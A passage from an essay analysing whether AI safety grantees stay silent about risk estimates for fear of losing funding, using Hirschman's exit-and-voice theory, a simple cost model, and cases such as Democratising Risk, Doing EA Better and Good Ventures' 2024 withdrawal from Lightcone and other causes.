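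Some grantees may also be quiet because they are powerful. In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take anything. A funder that expects a complaint and knows it would have to give way does better to leave the money alone. Clark and colleagues point to the Wallenberg family, which controlled about 40% of the Swedish stock market. It could have moved its capital abroad, so even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low without a public campaign to persuade them. A large research group that the funder always consults in advance would have just as little reason to protest in public.

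Grantees can be silent because they are content, powerless or influential, and counting public disagreements won't show which. Following the same people as their options change would work better. If researchers begin to publish low estimates of AI risk soon after they find other funding or leave the field, their earlier silence probably wasn't agreement. They could still have changed their minds, so it would help to know what they had told friends beforehand.

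A grantee with no alternative can also gain from the funder's ignorance. Suppose the funder above, with *L* at 1.5, doesn't know whether a complaining grantee has another offer, and puts the probability that it does at *p*. Giving way is worth 1.5 to the funder. Ignoring the complaint is worth 1 if the grantee leaves and 2.5 if it stays, or 2.5 − 1.5*p* on average. The funder should therefore give way if *p* is at least two thirds. A grantee without another offer might then get its money back by seeming to have one. That would be hard in AI safety, where funders often share advisers.

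### Speaking with nowhere to go

Hirschman argued that people who can't leave can still have influence, because they use their voice with special energy. The Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater in 1964 and the Democrats nominated George McGovern in 1972, even though a standard theory of elections implies that a party can ignore its most extreme supporters, since they have no other party to vote for. Unlike grantees, who have no formal say over grants, these activists had a formal way to influence the choice of candidate.

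Hirschman also came to think he had been too quick to treat voice as a burden. In 1970, protests broke out across the United States over the invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University. People plainly valued taking part for its own sake. He suggested that joining a movement for a policy can be the next best thing to having the policy. He expected this mainly where the public interest is at stake. For example, customers who dislike the taste of a food buy something else, but they protest if the food is dangerous.

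In the game, this would make *c* negative. If the grantee with no second funder gets a satisfaction of 0.1 from speaking, it will speak even though it knows the funder will ignore it. Clark and colleagues rule this out by assuming that *c* is positive, which seems wrong for at least some people who work on AI risk. Many of them chose the field because they thought lives depended on it. This satisfaction probably encourages upward dissent more than downward dissent, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone can join a movement, while someone who puts the risk at 1% is mostly correcting other people's estimates. Some people do enjoy being the only sceptic, though.

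*Taking Voice Seriously*, an essay on how political scientists have used Hirschman's book, argues that the game of Clark and colleagues leaves out much of politics. The game starts with citizens who have already organised, and assumes that each side can gain only at the other's expense and has all the information it needs. Real governments often don't know how much a policy hurts until people complain. The essay borrows the example of a dictator who wonders whether he can safely raise water charges fivefold. Nobody can do without water, so people have a strong reason to organise, and a sensible dictator would raise the price in stages and stop at the first signs of protest. He learns something he needs to know from the protest even though the protesters have no way out.

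The essay concludes that organisations respond best at two extremes. They respond to exit when leaving is very easy and to voice when it is impossible. Little improves in the wide range between, where leaving is too hard for most people but still possible for some.

AI safety funding seems to fall in that middle range, since there are several other funders but few could replace a large grant. If the essay is right, one more small funder could make matters worse by giving the boldest researchers somewhere to go and leaving everyone else as dependent as before. But the essay's curves are theoretical and aren't estimated from data. Grantees are also badly placed to organise. They compete for the same money, and more accurate risk estimates would benefit everyone in the field, including those who kept quiet, so each grantee has a reason to let someone else start the argument. The community is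 small, though, and many members know one another, which makes it easier to arrange something like a joint letter.

Hirschman's theory is probably too imprecise, since his book has led one group of scholars to say that voice needs exit and another to say that voice thrives without it. The political philosopher Brian Barry complained in 1974 that loyalty, Hirschman's name for the attachment that keeps unhappy members from leaving, was an "ad hoc equation-filler" that could explain almost any outcome. Barry also pointed out that leaving and speaking are separate decisions, since a researcher can resign and publish the reasons, or stay and say nothing.

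Clark and colleagues likewise blame the lack of a formal model for much confusion and inconsistent results. Their model is an improvement because it is precise enough to be tested, but it gets some of that precision by assuming that all voice is costly and that the powerful side has nothing to learn. Both assumptions are doubtful for a research funder.

### How a funder differs from a monopolist

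A monopolist is the only seller in a market, and its customers pay it. Coefficient Giving pays its grantees, so it is closer to a monopsonist, the only buyer in a market. A shop loses money when a customer leaves, but when a grantee leaves, Coefficient Giving keeps the money and can give it to someone else. Like the Nigerian managers, its staff can therefore lose grantees without any fall in revenue to alert them.

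That doesn't make *L* zero. Hirschman noted in his later article that a firm that has spent years teaching a specialised supplier what it needs would have to start again with a new one, and the supplier would lose its investment too. Both sides therefore have a reason to talk before they part. The relationship between Coefficient Giving and a group like Redwood Research is much like this. Few groups have that experience, so the funder can't easily replace one.

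An independent researcher can replace a small grant more easily, so *E* may well be above 0, but a large funder would hardly notice if one such person left. The large nonprofit is in almost the opposite position, with a high *L* and few other places to get its budget. In the game, a grantee uses voice only if the funder would miss it and it could leave, and neither of these grantees clearly meets both conditions. The researcher would leave and the nonprofit would stay, both without objecting. The nonprofit's employees have more freedom than it does, since many could get jobs at AI companies, but they would then be leaving grant-funded work altogether.

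*E* also depends on what a person believes. A researcher who rates the risk very low has few other funders to turn to, so exit may mean leaving the field. Moving between funders that share an estimate of the risk would do little to challenge it. Hirschman described dissatisfied customers who keep switching between equally bad suppliers, so that each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones and no supplier notices a problem.

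A decline in the accuracy of a field's beliefs is also harder to see than a decline in train service. Passengers know when a train is late, but nobody can check today whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% or 20%. If the field's beliefs become less accurate, most people in it won't feel dissatisfied, because they hold those beliefs. A researcher also can't escape the consequences by changing funder or career, since governments may still act on the wrong estimate. Hirschman made a similar point about parents who move their children to private schools but still have to live among people whom the public schools taught badly. In both cases, people have a reason to keep speaking up after they leave, because the problem still affects them.

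Voice is especially useful when neither the provider nor the customer knows exactly what good service is. Hirschman's example was day care for small children, where a detailed complaint teaches the staff more than a silent departure. Similarly, Coefficient Giving's staff learn very little if a researcher leaves for another funder without explanation, but if the researcher writes that the staff's estimate counts the same danger twice, the staff can check.

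The game differs most from Hirschman's theory in what the powerful side wants. In the game, the government took the benefit on purpose and would like to keep it. Hirschman saw decline as an accident that managers would want to fix if they knew about it. A funder that has misjudged the risk from AI is closer to Hirschman's case, because it gains nothing from being wrong and may be wasting hundreds of millions of dollars.

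This changes the result for the grantee with no second funder. Suppose the funder will restore the money if the grantee convinces its staff that their timeline is wrong, and the grantee thinks it has a probability *q* of convincing them. Speaking is then worth *q* − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the grantee should speak if it thinks it has more than a 20% chance, even though it can't leave. If it fears for its next grant and *c* is 0.6, it needs more than a 60% chance. A funder that wants the truth can therefore get honest criticism from people who depend on it completely, as long as they think it might listen and that speaking will do them little harm.

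Critics have some reason to think that Coefficient Giving might listen, since it has asked others to correct its blind spots and Berger has conceded that some colleagues predicted AI progress better than he did. But those colleagues had years to make their case, and an outsider has less time. Staff who hear from many disappointed applicants also have good reason to be sceptical when one of them says that the funder's whole view of AI is mistaken, and senior staff may have built their reputations on the existing estimate. A funder that sincerely wants true beliefs can still find its critics tiresome, and it will then behave rather like a lazy monopoly.

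The game fits least well when a researcher doesn't want anything from the funder. A researcher who publishes a 1% estimate of extinction risk may be writing for other researchers, journalists or governments, and can succeed even if Coefficient Giving's staff never read it. The prospect of being ignored by one funder then doesn't explain silence well. Such a researcher is more likely to stay silent because they have nothing new to say, or because they think speaking will harm them.

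## What a grantee stands to lose by disagreeing in public

Coefficient Giving tells applicants that they may disagree with its staff. But a researcher who wonders what they might lose by publishing a sceptical blog post still has to guess, mostly from how the organisation awards and renews grants.

### From first contact to renewal

Coefficient Giving's staff find most grantees themselves and only occasionally invite open applications. On an older page for grant-seekers, Open Philanthropy warned that it expected to fund very few unsolicited proposals and might not answer inquiries. Several open calls for AI work have closed, including the one for AI governance in January 2026, because staff wanted more time to look for gaps themselves. *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's call for people to found AI safety initiatives, was open in September. A researcher whose post annoyed an investigator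 could therefore miss out on a grant because the investigator never got in touch, and would have no refusal to ask about.

Even if an investigator contacts an applicant, an unenthusiastic note to senior colleagues after the first conversation can be enough for the funder to drop the application. The applicant may know only that the call was friendly and no grant followed.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance included "strategic judgment" in its criteria. Staff also told applicants that knowing the thinking behind the funder's AI grants would probably improve their odds, though they expected many strong applicants to hold quite different views. Disagreement could probably hurt applicants most when their judgment is assessed, even if nobody wants to punish it. A reviewer who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% may honestly think that an applicant who puts it at 0.1%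 reasons badly. Funders can't avoid assessing how well people reason, but an applicant rejected for this reason loses the money just as if the funder had meant to punish the disagreement.

Coefficient Giving's 2025 *Request for Proposals* on technical safety research listed 21 areas, which the funder admitted leaned towards what the evaluators already knew. It set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, and steered undecided applicants to other areas. Someone who wanted to question the usual risk estimates would naturally have applied under the conceptual heading. The high bar made work on those estimates harder to fund, but it wasn't a penalty for dissent, because it also applied to people who accepted them.

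In *What to expect when applying for a grant from the GCRCB team*, the Open Philanthropy team that funds training and recruitment said it shared applications by default with staff and selected outside advisers, unless the applicant asked for something to stay confidential. The field is so small that an adviser could easily be someone the applicant has criticised.

The investigator and senior staff usually make the final decision within a week or two, without hearing from the applicant again. They can also penalise an applicant by approving a smaller grant, since applicants have already explained how they would use grants of different sizes. If a group asked for $1 million and got $600,000, hardly anyone would suspect a punishment.

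First grants for AI governance typically ran for one or two years, and those for technical projects for six months to two years, so new grantees soon have to ask for more funding. An investigator commonly checks in every six months. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains that staff follow progress mainly through calls and direct requests for information. The written reports that one partner foundation requires play no part in renewals, and staff typically don't see them. This saves grantees a lot of paperwork, but it also means that staff base much of their opinion of a grantee on conversations that leave little record.

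A renewal requires a new investigation, which focuses on progress so far and the case for more money. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, when the animal welfare team declines a renewal, it often funds the grantee for one more year at the same level, at its sole discretion. If the AI teams work in a similar way, a grantee whose renewal looks doubtful could still lose a year's funding by disagreeing in public.

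Some parts of the grantmaking process protect dissenters. Certain senior staff can recommend small grants without the standard approval, so a dissenter may need the support of only one of them. A grantee is also unlikely to be penalized after conditional approval, since the funder pays almost every grant that gets that far.

### Refusals without reasons

Applicants to the governance call could expect no feedback in most cases, and Coefficient Giving gave the same warning in a later call for forecasting projects. Staff wanted to spend their time on the most promising proposals. In October 2024 they had so many governance applications that they raised the bar, and they warned that they would turn down some proposals they would previously have taken forward. A researcher who published a sceptical essay that September and was refused in November could have blamed either the essay or the number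 of applications. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that most guesses he had come across about why it declined something were wrong.

Applicants to other funders have the same problem. *Grantmakers should give more feedback* describes a visit to the office hours of the EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller funder, at a London conference in 2022, where many other people had the same complaint. A junior grantmaker had argued that detailed feedback is rarely worth the time, especially for rejected applicants.

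Grantmakers also have a kinder reason to keep refusals private. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* warns that if funders published their refusals, other funders might reject the same applicants. It anonymises the rejected projects it describes, many of which later got money from someone else. This privacy therefore helps rejected applicants find other funding, but it hides the evidence that would show whether a funder treats dissenters worse.

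### A rough estimate of the cost

The formula below is only an illustration. Nobody has measured most of its terms, and it comes from neither Coefficient Giving nor any study.

Expected yearly cost = (perceived fall in the chance of renewal) × (share of budget from the funder) × (budget) × (1 − fraction replaceable elsewhere) + social cost

Suppose an organisation with an annual budget of $1 million gets 70% of it from one funder and could replace 30% of that money. Losing the funder would leave it $490,000 short each year. If its director thinks a public disagreement would lower the chance of renewal by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is 5% of that shortfall, or $24,500 a year. If the organisation could replace 80% of the money, the expected loss would be $7,000. There are also social losses, including friendships and invitations, which could easily outweigh the financial loss for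 someone whose friends all work in the field.

A 70% share is not extreme. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26 million in grants to the centre since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving. At that share, the first figure would be $31,150.

The formula probably understates the danger to an organisation that couldn't survive the loss. If failing to renew would close it, the director should count the whole budget, which makes the figure 5% of $1 million, or $50,000. The fraction replaceable elsewhere could also shrink if AI companies lost value. One commenter in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) thought the chance of the leading AI companies losing most of their value within two years was, if anything, above 10%. Chen suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI, so the main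 funder and its alternatives could become poorer together. Someone who had argued that AI progress would be slow might then be proved right just as the other funders ran short of money.

The 5 points are also an average. They could mean a 1 in 10 chance that an offended reviewer cuts the probability of renewal by 50 points, and no effect otherwise. Disagreeing in public could even raise the probability of renewal, since a careful argument against the funder's view might impress its staff.

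The organisation has to weigh this cost against what it gains by speaking, and most of the gain goes to other people. Suppose a good critique of the usual risk estimates would be worth $100,000 in total to the people who rely on them. The organisation that publishes it might get 5% of that, or $5,000, through a better reputation. That is less than the cost in either case ($24,500 or $7,000), so it stays silent. If 30% of the money is replaceable, a feared fall of just over 1 point would be enough to keep it quiet, and if 80% is replaceable, it would take about 3.6 points.

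The field as a whole loses more than it gains when a grantee stays silent. It loses a critique worth $100,000, while the grantee avoids a much smaller cost. Most of that cost wouldn't be a loss to the field, because the funder can give the money to another group.

### Why fear can outlast the evidence

Suppose Coefficient Giving normally refuses 20% of renewals, but would refuse 25% of dissenters' renewals if it punished dissent. Both numbers are invented. A grantee who thinks there is a 50% chance that it punishes dissent should raise that to 56% after seeing one dissenter lose a renewal, or lower it to 48% after seeing one get renewed. Seeing ten dissenters in a row get renewed would only lower it from 50% to 34%.

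A study with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual standard of significance, would need about 1,100 dissenters and 1,100 grantees who had kept quiet, together roughly twice the field's full-time workforce in 2025. A penalty big enough to silence the organisation in the example would therefore be practically undetectable, even by Coefficient Giving's own leadership. If dissenters lost 70% of their renewals, though, a dozen cases in each group would probably be enough to detect the penalty.

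Few people test whether they would lose funding by disagreeing in public, and those who try it have the least to fear. If a tenured professor attacks the funder's timelines and keeps a grant, a junior researcher learns little about what would happen if they did the same. Open Philanthropy's *Managing funder grantee dynamics responsibly* encouraged staff to seek out critics who are "too powerful to care what we think" or just habitually blunt. Those critics can tell the funder what it has got wrong, but their experience won't reassure anyone more vulnerable.

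Open Philanthropy admitted in the same post that potential grantees often fear for their funding if they criticise it, and that its staff get little pushback by default. It suggested asking people what they would complain about at the water cooler, making a visible change in response to criticism where possible, and sending grantees an anonymous survey. These are sensible ways to get private criticism of the funder, but they are less useful to someone who wants to publish an unusual risk estimate. Even in an anonymous survey, a grantee can hardly describe a specific complaint without revealing which grant they mean. Coefficient Giving also has a confidential reporting channel run by an outside company, but it is for violations of ethical or professional standards, so an applicant who was refused without a reason would have little to report.

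Grantees also read a lot into small signs from funders. Open Philanthropy found that when its staff told a grantee an activity might be good, the grantee occasionally came back with a major proposal for it despite thinking it was a bad idea. An offhand remark about AI timelines could have a similar effect on what a grantee publishes.

Managers can add to the fear. Suppose the organisation in the example employs someone on $150,000 who wants to publish a low risk estimate. If any cut fell proportionally on salaries, that employee's expected loss would be about $3,700. The director has to think about everyone's jobs, so they count the full $24,500 and ask for a softer draft or a delay. The employee may reasonably assume that the director knows something about the funder. A whole office can become cautious this way even if no one at Coefficient Giving has done anything.

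### The case for speaking anyway

In January 2023 a software engineer who had moved to Berkeley to work on LessWrong argued that people should publish their criticisms even if they lose grants by doing so. The engineer kept hearing that people were afraid of annoying an important funder, and was surprised that they acted on that fear.

| What you do | Your criticism | Funder supports you | Funder doesn't |
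|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | accurate | 1 | 2 |
| Publish | inaccurate | 3 | 4 |
| Stay silent | accurate | 5 | 6 |
| Stay silent | inaccurate | 7 | 8 |

People who stay silent fear outcomes 2 and 4. The engineer thought that they overestimate how likely and how painful these are, and underestimate how much silence damages the community's understanding. The engineer also accepted the harder conclusion that, even in the worst case, people should speak and bear the consequences. Pretending to hold other beliefs to get money from an intolerant funder doesn't produce better results in the long run. When the criticism is accurate, other people can respond to the funder's bad behaviour only if they see both the criticism and the loss of funding.

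The engineer was less categorical about outcome 4, since a funder might have a good reason to refuse someone whose criticism reveals a serious failure of reasoning. But the engineer attributed most such fears among people acting in good faith to imposter syndrome.

People may well overestimate the penalty, as the engineer claimed, but the engineer offered no data and said the argument came from personal experience. The list of outcomes can't settle the question either, because funders also refuse people who kept quiet. The answer depends on how much more often outcomes 2 and 4 happen to people who publish than outcomes 6 and 8 happen to people who don't, and that is very hard to find out when funders don't give reasons for refusals.

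They also weaken the argument for disagreeing in public at the risk of losing a grant. Other people can see that a critic lost a grant but not why, and by the invented figures above, one critic in five would have lost it even without speaking out. The community would therefore learn very little from one critic's loss. It would need to see what happened to many critics, or have the funder reveal its reason.

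One reader had also dismissed these fears as irrational, until an organisation committed to longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority) rejected the reader's application because the reader wasn't convinced of that view. The reader didn't resent the rejection and still thought silence was harmful, but concluded that staying silent was less irrational than it had seemed. The organisation was selecting people who shared its purpose, not retaliating against a critic, but the reader would have missed the opportunity either way.

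The engineer acknowledged having a safety net that many others lack. The realistic worst case was leaving AI risk work and returning to the software industry, with family nearby and no hurry to find a job.

Suppose the engineer and a policy researcher each live on a grant of $100,000 a year, and disagreeing in public gives each an extra 5% chance of losing it. If the engineer would take two months to find an equally good job and the researcher nine, their expected losses are about $830 and $3,750. Neither seems large enough to excuse keeping quiet about something important. But if the researcher did lose the grant, the loss would be $75,000. Someone with little in savings, or with a visa that depends on the job, can't treat that as a small average cost, and it seems too much to ask them to risk it for one more opinion about timelines.

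The engineer's strongest point is about pretending to hold beliefs. A researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models can keep their risk estimate private without pretending anything, but someone whose job is to publish risk estimates can't, because readers will take whatever they publish as their honest view. That person should give their real number or find other work, even if they have no industry career to go back to. A director deciding whether to publish on behalf of an organisation has a harder choice, because the staff who could lose their jobs may not have agreed to take the risk.

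## Reports of fear and records of withdrawn grants

Many people have said publicly that criticising the AI safety field's ideas could cost them funding, but very few have described losing any. Most of these reports come from within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many AI safety researchers and donors came to the field through it.

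### A paper that colleagues tried to stop

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They argued that the field lacked a rigorous and safe method and that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated it. *Doing EA Better*, a long anonymous critique of effective altruism from January 2023, explains that people who take this approach estimate the probability of catastrophe from each danger separately and mostly try to reduce each danger in isolation.

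More than 20 people reviewed the paper before it came out, and the authors had picked about half of them because they were likely to disagree with it. The published version was the 28th. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it. Some colleagues tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Senior scholars told Cremer and Kemp privately that criticising the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

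Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether this fear was warranted. Cremer later added that she had asked the senior scholars for their evidence and found it unconvincing, and that her experience with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite.

One commenter, who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism for three years and was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy, replied that the Future of Humanity Institute had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of Open Philanthropy grants, which were unlikely to stop because of one paper. Kemp's centre didn't appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no grant to lose. The commenter had also spent a lot of time looking for a clear case of retaliation and hadn't found one.

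This is decent evidence about existing grants, even though it comes from a future employee of the funder. It is weaker evidence about new grants, because Kemp's centre could still have hoped for a first one, and the database would have looked the same if the paper had ruined its chances.

The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, responded within days that he was sorry the authors had had to worry about funding. He offered to fund other people to write in-depth criticism of effective altruism or longtermism, and said he would try to consider any suggestions, or pass them on to others, by the end of January. The offer would probably reassure a junior researcher, but it covered criticism approved in advance, so a grantee who publishes without asking has no such promise.

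Cremer warned readers to consider more than what Open Philanthropy would do, because people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding believed it would punish criticism and acted on that belief. Critics could therefore face penalties in the field even if the funder tolerated criticism. Colleagues imposed the penalties she described, and there is no record that any funder did.

Some colleagues may also have mentioned funders because it was easier than saying what they thought of the paper. One anonymous commenter suggested something like this without evidence, and another reader angrily called the comment an attempt at character assassination. Outsiders would find this explanation hard to rule out. A manager who thinks a draft is weak can avoid a painful conversation by blaming the donors, and the author will then believe the donors are intolerant.

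*Democratising Risk* mainly criticises methodology, with some criticism of prominent people. Someone could accept all its arguments and still put the risk from AI at 50%.

### About ten anonymous critics

Around ten people contributed to *Doing EA Better*, which is more than 20,000 words long. Most worked on existential risk, and most were living on precarious grants or using up their savings while applying for more grants. They withheld their names because they thought speaking openly would endanger their careers and future funding.

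They divided criticism into two kinds. "Shallow" critiques are technical adjustments, such as rating a project 12% higher than before, and the authors said the movement was very open to them. "Deep" critiques suggest that the movement's basic approach is wrong or attack its powerful figures, and the authors thought making one would drastically reduce a person's chances of funding.

Their complaint doesn't fit most disagreement about risk estimates very well. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% when colleagues say 10% is proposing an adjustment, and the authors said people welcomed that kind of criticism. The fear they described would apply much better to someone who argued that AI poses no catastrophic risk worth planning for.

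Their evidence for a penalty was indirect. They believed funders were sincere in saying they valued a range of views. But they saw few unorthodox projects get money, thought that grantmakers had very similar backgrounds and opinions, and had seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the researchers weren't "value-aligned" enough. They also cited the treatment of Cremer and Kemp, which they said caused conflict at Kemp's centre for much of 2021. This may partly confirm Cremer and Kemp's account from people who were there, but since the authors are anonymous, they may equally be repeating what Cremer and Kemp said.

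One reader asked for one concrete example of a good deep critique that the movement had failed to consider properly. Another pointed to an essay the authors had already mentioned, which its pseudonymous author had entered in a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism. It warned about conflicts of interest and the danger of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. It won nothing, and Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed soon afterwards. The essay's author had feared for their career, and the warning proved right, so this is a good example of criticism the movement should have taken more seriously. But it criticized a donor, the donor wasn't Moskovitz, and failing to win a prize is much milder than losing a grant.

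A former researcher at one of the movement's main organisations objected that people who publish anonymously can't use their own anonymity as proof that critics have to hide. The anonymous critics replied that suppressed criticism is by definition unpublished, so nobody should expect a long list of examples. Both points seem right to methodologists and sceptics. Together they mean that anonymous testimony can show that some people are afraid, but can establish almost nothing about whether their fear is justified.

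The same objector gave two examples of critics who had done well. Leopold Aschenbrenner criticised the movement's views on economic growth when he was very young, and was rewarded for it. More recently, some little-known authors argued that interest rates showed financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI soon, since people who expected to be much richer or dead would have less reason to save. Readers liked the essay even though it contradicted much of the movement's own research on timelines. This example is the closest in the argument to the disagreements about AI discussed here, and the essay's authors seem to have gained from publishing it.

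People also use pseudonyms for reasons unrelated to money. One person who posted under a pseudonym about sexual relationships in the community wrote that they wouldn't have signed the post even if funding had been spread across more donors.

### A refusal with a stated reason

Only one of these accounts includes a confirmed penalty. It comes from the applicant whom a longtermist organisation rejected for not being convinced of longtermism. The applicant had explained these doubts in an essay that effective altruism's introductory handbook now features as its critical piece on longtermism.

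The cause is clear only because the organisation was honest about it. The applicant appreciated this and hesitated to tell the story, for fear of discouraging other organisations from explaining their refusals. However, longtermism is a moral view, and a person can reject it and still think that AI will probably kill everyone alive today, or accept it and think that AI is fairly safe.

### Who is uncomfortable criticising whom

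In early 2023, Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small research group on forecasting and evaluation, tried to describe the problem without blaming anyone in particular. Funders made him very nervous even though he had worked in grantmaking and knew many of them personally. He wrote that for people who knew them less well, upsetting a funder could feel like a lifetime ban from the movement's senior jobs. He asked whether honest criticism of a manager was worth even a 3% chance of resentment.

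Gooen thought that the best-informed critics mostly stayed silent and that the loudest were people with little to lose. If so, the public record contains too few good criticisms and makes funders look more tolerant than they are.

Gooen also thought the discomfort varied between subjects. In his view, GiveWell could assess global health charities frankly because it wasn't friends with their leaders, whereas people who might assess longtermist organisations go to the same conferences as the staff. He made a partial exception for AI safety, where he saw many candid discussions of strategies and research directions. His account is therefore better evidence that people fear judging particular organisations and their funders than that they fear disagreeing about AI.

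Gooen relied on his own experience, on what people had told him and on management books, and he said he wasn't trying to prove the problem was severe. One early reader didn't believe discomfort was a problem. A philosopher who had often criticised the movement replied that people who feel free to speak tend to assume everyone else does too. He regularly met people who found longtermism implausible but had concluded that it wasn't smart to say so, which he thought was sensible.

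An academic who writes a blog attacking effective altruism reported nearly the opposite. The academic said effective altruists read the blog closely, kept sending invitations to speak at their events, and were more open to criticism than other intellectual communities the academic belonged to. The academic had still sometimes been frightened, and didn't want to speak for critics in other positions. These accounts are compatible if the movement treats outside critics well but people who depend on its grants still stay quiet.

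Another commenter thought the problem in AI safety was that people ignored critics. A qualified machine-learning researcher had published critical posts about deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might pretend to share its developers' goals during training. The posts had received one or two thoughtful replies at most, while the same forum was full of alarm about new language models. Researchers who expect to be ignored have a reason to stay silent even if no funder would mind their criticism.

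### What Good Ventures stopped funding

The clearest record of lost funding dates from June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several sub-causes. These made up less than 10% of any one programme, and the foundation closed no programme entirely. It said its leaders had expanded too fast and wanted to concentrate on work they felt more "bought in" to. It apologised to the affected grantees, said the decision was not a judgment on the value of their work, and acknowledged that it was probably giving up important opportunities. It took full responsibility for the decision, which Open Philanthropy's staff had not made.

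Good Ventures didn't publish a list of what it would stop funding. Grantees, staff and commenters pieced together the following over the next year or so. The 2023 row records an earlier decision by Open Philanthropy.

| Work affected | What happened | Change by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of farmed invertebrates and wild animals | Good Ventures left in 2024 | None announced |
| Digital minds (whether AI systems could have moral standing) | Good Ventures declined to fund it | Open again |
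| Lightcone's projects other than LessWrong | Final grant in 2023 | None announced |
| Building the "rationality" community | Good Ventures closed to it in 2024 | None announced |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy | Good Ventures declined to fund it | Wider range considered, case by case |
| Some work on macrostrategy (humanity's long-term prospects) | Good Ventures declined to fund it | Wider range considered, case by case |

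In the first row, the funding was clearly lost because of the research topic. A reply in the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding...* describes Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, losing its funding for invertebrate and wild animal work. That money had supported much of its output for 18 months. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, agreed to fund the insect research through 2026, but other projects had no secure replacement. Nobody has suggested that Rethink Priorities lost the money because of its staff's views on AI.

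### Moskovitz's reasons and Habryka's

Moskovitz explained the decision in a long public argument with Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure. He said he spent some energy on almost every cause he funded, and that this was harder when he wasn't convinced of it. For example, he had long considered whether insects deserved money that could go to chickens, cows or pigs, and still wasn't persuaded. He had deferred to others for years until it became too much. He also saw the movement becoming less attractive to other donors as it funded more of this work.

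Moskovitz felt responsible for what grantees did with the money, including things he hadn't known about. He didn't want to discover again that he had paid to give a platform to "somebody I personally loathe". He recalled that many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because of a 2019 grant to a group that later backed Boudin. The grant was for unrelated work, and he hadn't voted for Boudin.

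Habryka thought reputation was the main reason. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast with Timothy Telleen-Lawton and a co-host, he said Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a project had to be both good and obviously safe for the donor's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided, and Habryka agreed. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts published and read out at the end.

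At the time of the withdrawal, Alexander Berger had already given Open Philanthropy's side in general terms. He apologised for the surprise, confirmed that Good Ventures hadn't been deferring to his staff, and said that he and his staff would now face somewhat more constraints. Habryka thought this badly understated the change.

Part of Habryka's explanation was a guess that the couple had strong opinions about work that might hurt their reputation or was "weird" in ways that caused other problems. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right. He gave the example of research on digital minds, which he thought encouraged people to believe that AI safety was about conscious machines, as in the *Terminator* films. He later withdrew the reply because readers took him to be talking only about public relations.

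A commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* collected Moskovitz's objections to that reading, in which he repeatedly said that energy, attention, stress and political influence were also limited, and more so than money. Another commenter thought Moskovitz was broadly confirming Habryka's account and disliked only the wording. A third asked whether energy, attention and the rest were simply the things that a good reputation protects.

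Both men were probably partly right. Concern about reputation doesn't explain the cuts to animal work very well if, as one commenter believed, most hostile press coverage had been about areas that Good Ventures kept, including AI risk. But a wish to save attention doesn't explain why the foundation would refuse an organisation that did a little rationality work and had a strong case on other grounds. Moskovitz also chose to explain less than he could have, because he thought effective altruists would use any further details to attack him. Grantees therefore had to guess where the limits were, which tends to make people stay well inside them.

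### The "chilling effect"

In the same argument, Moskovitz made his best-known concession, that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He was talking about Open Philanthropy's staff, though critics could easily quote the line as an admission that his money silences AI researchers. He said that many of the staff agreed with Habryka and that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost a job over the dispute. He trusted Habryka's impression of how they felt more than his own because he didn't work in their office.

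So Moskovitz's concession isn't independent evidence of a chilling effect, because he was accepting Habryka's report of one. The concession also concerned decisions about which causes to fund. Still, a donor who didn't care about the problem is unlikely to have conceded this in public or promised to try to reduce the effect. If Open Philanthropy's own staff were reluctant to argue with him, grantees had more reason to be, since they know him less well.

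### Lightcone's lost funding

Lightcone, the most prominent AI safety organisation to lose this funding, lost it in two steps. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* records grants of $2.96 million over two years. About an eighth of that, $370,000, was an "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong. Good Ventures announced its withdrawal a year later.

After the 2024 decision, Lightcone seemed to lose all access to Good Ventures' money. In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding*, Rufus Pollock quoted a description of the new rule, which said that Open Philanthropy couldn't use Good Ventures' money for any organisation that did almost any "rationality community building", even as a small fraction of its work. Pollock noted that this was much more explicit than Good Ventures' own announcement.

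Members of the rationality community, which grew up around LessWrong, try to improve their reasoning. They often practise "decoupling", judging an argument separately from its author's other opinions. Moskovitz objected to this because he thought it made room for people with repugnant views. Lighthaven, Lightcone's venue in Berkeley, had just hosted Manifest, a conference that drew bad publicity over some attendees' racist views. Moskovitz said he couldn't know every grantee and had needed to draw broad lines. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, even if funding it did more good than harm on average.

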